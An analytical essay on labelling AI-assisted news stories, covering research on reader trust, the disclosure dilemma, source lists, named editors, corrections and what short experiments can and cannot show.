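Labelling a story with the percentage written by AI is the weakest idea. If AI wrote 30% of a court story, including the sentence naming the defendant, readers can't tell from the figure whether the name is right. A badge has a similar problem unless someone independent awards it and can withdraw it.

A more practical problem with the information button is that many readers may miss it. In *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, by Trusting News, an organisation that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, more than 80% of people noticed labels at the bottom of an article or in the sidebar. Only 44% noticed labels that appeared when they moved the cursor over them, and only 26% did so on translated stories. A publisher could put one informative line in plain view and the rest behind the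 button, which would also fit the EU code's rule that the label be visible without a click.

Unlike Prajod and colleagues, Trusting News also found that longer labels helped. In a web experiment with a roughly representative sample of Americans, confidence in the news organisation rose as the label added an explanation of how journalists had used AI, a statement that a person had reviewed the result, and the reason for using AI. Confidence was still highest with no label or with one stating that journalists had used no AI.

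Both studies' findings can be right, because the participants and questions differed and each detailed label combined several elements. The detailed label in the Dutch-led study included a sentence of corporate principles that may have put readers off, while the one in the American study explained AI's role step by step. Neither experiment shows that readers react badly to the useful parts of a label, such as an address for reporting errors. To test that, researchers would have to add and remove one sentence at a time.

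People in the American experiment also noticed longer labels more often, which complicates the comparison. A short label can therefore seem harmless in everyday use partly because readers overlook it, in which case it has not informed them.

### The disclosure dilemma

Suppose two local newspapers use the same AI tool to draft council stories, and an editor at each checks every draft against the minutes. Only one labels its stories to disclose the use of AI. Readers trust those stories somewhat less, although they are just as reliable, so that newspaper loses subscribers and the other has no reason to start labelling. Researchers call this the disclosure dilemma or transparency dilemma.

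Trusting News worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that put AI labels on real news stories and invited readers to answer a survey. After seeing the label, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. In earlier research by the same organisation, 94% of respondents said they wanted journalists to be open about AI.

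The 42% probably overstates the reaction of ordinary readers. People with strong views about AI were more likely to fill in the survey, and 30% of respondents thought newsrooms should never use it. Four in five had at least a bachelor's degree. In the organisation's controlled experiments, the losses of trust were small. Labels saying that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents reduced trust by a statistically significant amount, but labels saying that it had drafted or summarised a story did not. Labels for translation made almost no difference. Some of these small differences may be noise, since it would be odd for readers to mind transcription more than drafting.

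Reporters face the same dilemma inside the newsroom. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes journalists who were reluctant to discuss their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness or weak editorial standards. It argues that hiding AI use becomes reasonable in those conditions. An editor may then never learn which quotations need an extra check.

A legal duty to disclose AI use would remove part of the advantage of the newspaper that doesn't disclose it, because its rival's label would no longer stand out. The duty would not restore readers' trust, since according to UVA Darden, disclosure lowers trust by the same amount whether it is voluntary or compulsory. The EU's rules would also change nothing for the two newspapers in the example, because an editor checks both papers' stories, which exempts them from labelling.

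### Lower trust may be correct

Readers may be right to trust AI-written news less, which would change the dilemma. In the audit, hallucinated claims were far more common in articles the detector had labelled AI-generated. A reader who knew only that an article was in that group should trust it much less, perhaps by more than the 7 to 14 points in the 2022 experiments. A publisher that wants to keep readers' trust in such articles should make them more accurate.

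But those experiments found the same penalty for true news as for false. A useful label would help readers decide which stories to doubt. "AI-generated" alone can't do this, because the label is the same whether someone checked the article line by line or nobody read it. The penalty is too large for a checked article and may be too small for an unchecked one.

Most experiments don't distinguish between these cases because they measure average trust and treat any fall as a harm. A better test would give readers a mixture of accurate and inaccurate AI-written stories and measure whether a label helped them tell the two apart. A label that lowered trust in the inaccurate stories by 20 points and in the accurate ones by two would then count as a success, even though average trust fell.

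### Sources and named editors

Toff and Simon found a more promising remedy in listing the sources that the AI had drawn on, which removed most of the loss of trust. Readers can also check those sources themselves, whereas they have to take the publisher's word that a person reviewed the article.

Few readers will check a list of sources. Among people who get news from chatbots, only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder. A list of links may reassure the rest even if they never open one. The linked pages may also fail to support the text, as Wolf River Electric alleges happened with Google's AI Overview. If publishers use source lists to win back trust, an editor needs to open each link before readers rely on it.

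Naming the responsible editor is a common recommendation, but its effect on trust is less certain. Prajod cites sources including a 2026 experiment in Chile by Sebastián Valenzuela and colleagues to support current guidelines that suggest naming the editor, stating that there was human oversight, and providing a way to report errors. The experiment used a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features of a news story at once and estimate how much each one affects people's choices. This design suits the subject because readers weigh a byline together with the outlet and the topic.

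The detailed labels in the Dutch-led experiment mentioned a human journalist or editors without naming anyone, so their failure isn't evidence against naming someone. The Kansas result gives some reason to think a name would help, since readers suspected AI when they saw none. A fair test would compare "reviewed by an editor" with "Maria Lopez checked this story against the council's minutes" on otherwise identical articles. Even if the second version didn't increase trust, readers with a complaint would know whom to contact.

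In the UK survey by Ipsos, 43% said they would be more likely to trust AI in news if somebody fact-checked the output. Some of the others may not believe any label. Trusting News found that learning AI was involved affected people more than the explanation reassured them.

### What happens when readers find out later

A publisher that doesn't disclose its use of AI avoids losing readers' trust only as long as nobody finds out. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on AI disclosure for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). Participants consistently trusted those who admitted using AI less than those who said nothing, but trust was lowest when somebody else exposed the use. The participants judged managers, professors, analysts and investment funds, so the size of the effect may differ for newspapers.

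The decision to stay silent depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs a publisher *d* in trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, silence is cheaper when:

q × e < d

If being caught using AI without saying so harms a news outlet three times as much as disclosing it would, the outlet is better off staying silent whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. For a single routine story in a small newspaper, the chance is probably far lower than that.

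The risk is greater for a publisher that hides its use of AI every day. If each hidden AI story has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that readers discover at least one of 100 is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). They may then wonder about the other 99 and about the stories that reporters wrote themselves. A large newspaper with a reputation to protect therefore has a good reason to disclose its use of AI, while a site that can close and reopen under a different name has almost none.

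Readers also suspect AI where there is no label. In the Reuters Institute survey, about 15% said they always or often came across unlabelled stories they thought AI might have helped to make. Some of these suspicions must be wrong, so a publisher that never discloses its use of AI may lose some trust over stories made without it.

### Blame and corrections

Surveys have asked people whether they would blame the editor, the company or the software if an AI-written story defamed somebody, but only as a hypothetical. No published experiment appears to have shown readers the same error under an AI byline and under a reporter's byline, then measured whom they blamed.

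Research on mixed teams of people and AI outside journalism has found that people tend to assume the AI had little autonomy, and so hold its human teammate more responsible for a mistake. If newspaper readers reason the same way, a correction that blames "an AI tool" will do little to protect the editor who approved the story, and a reporter whose name a company has put on an AI rewrite could take most of the blame for a sentence she never saw.

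No experiment seems to have compared corrections signed by AI with corrections signed by a person. Nieman Lab (2023) describes the closest evidence, a study of ordinary corrections. Participants learned from either the Canadian broadcaster CBC or a third party that the CBC had wrongly reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Those who heard from the CBC understood the facts better, but trust in the CBC's reporting fell in both groups.

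The study suggests that publishers benefit from correcting their errors. If they don't, they lose trust anyway once outsiders find the error, and their readers end up less well informed. A correction may reduce trust in the short run, as a label does, but anyone the story harmed still needs it.

An experiment on AI corrections would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same false story, under either an AI byline or a reporter's name. A week later they would see a correction from the AI desk, from a named editor or with no name attached. Researchers could then test what people remembered, whom they blamed and whether they came back to the site. The study would need to be large, with about 1,560 people for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share who trust the publisher.

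In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults conducted between 29 July and 10 August, 35% expected AI to make it harder to correct false information. Only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, so most will depend on publishers to find the errors.

### What a short experiment can't show

In a typical experiment, researchers give people a few articles from a made-up outlet, tell them to look at the label, and question them immediately afterward. Subscribers reading a familiar newspaper may skip the label, or see it so often that it means little to them. They have also had years to learn whether the paper gets things right and corrects its mistakes.

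These differences could make a label's effect smaller or larger. If only 26% of readers notice a label, as with the hidden notices on translated stories, its average effect will be much smaller than in a laboratory, where nearly everyone reads it. But a small loss of trust in each story might add up over a year. Most people have not had time to get used to labels, since only 19% in the Reuters Institute survey said they saw them daily, and only 6% in Britain.

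Trust scores can also mislead about what readers will do. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers took a quiz that showed how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The quiz lowered their trust in news, including in the newspaper itself. But they visited its website more often in the following days, and five months later subscribers who had taken the quiz were less likely to have cancelled. They seem to have valued a reliable newspaper more after seeing how easily they could be fooled elsewhere.

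The quiz was about fakes in general, so the result can't show how subscribers would respond to learning that the newspaper's own stories came from AI. A publisher could find out by giving groups of subscribers different truthful labels for six months, such as one line or a list of sources, and comparing how many in each group renew, open the sources and report errors.
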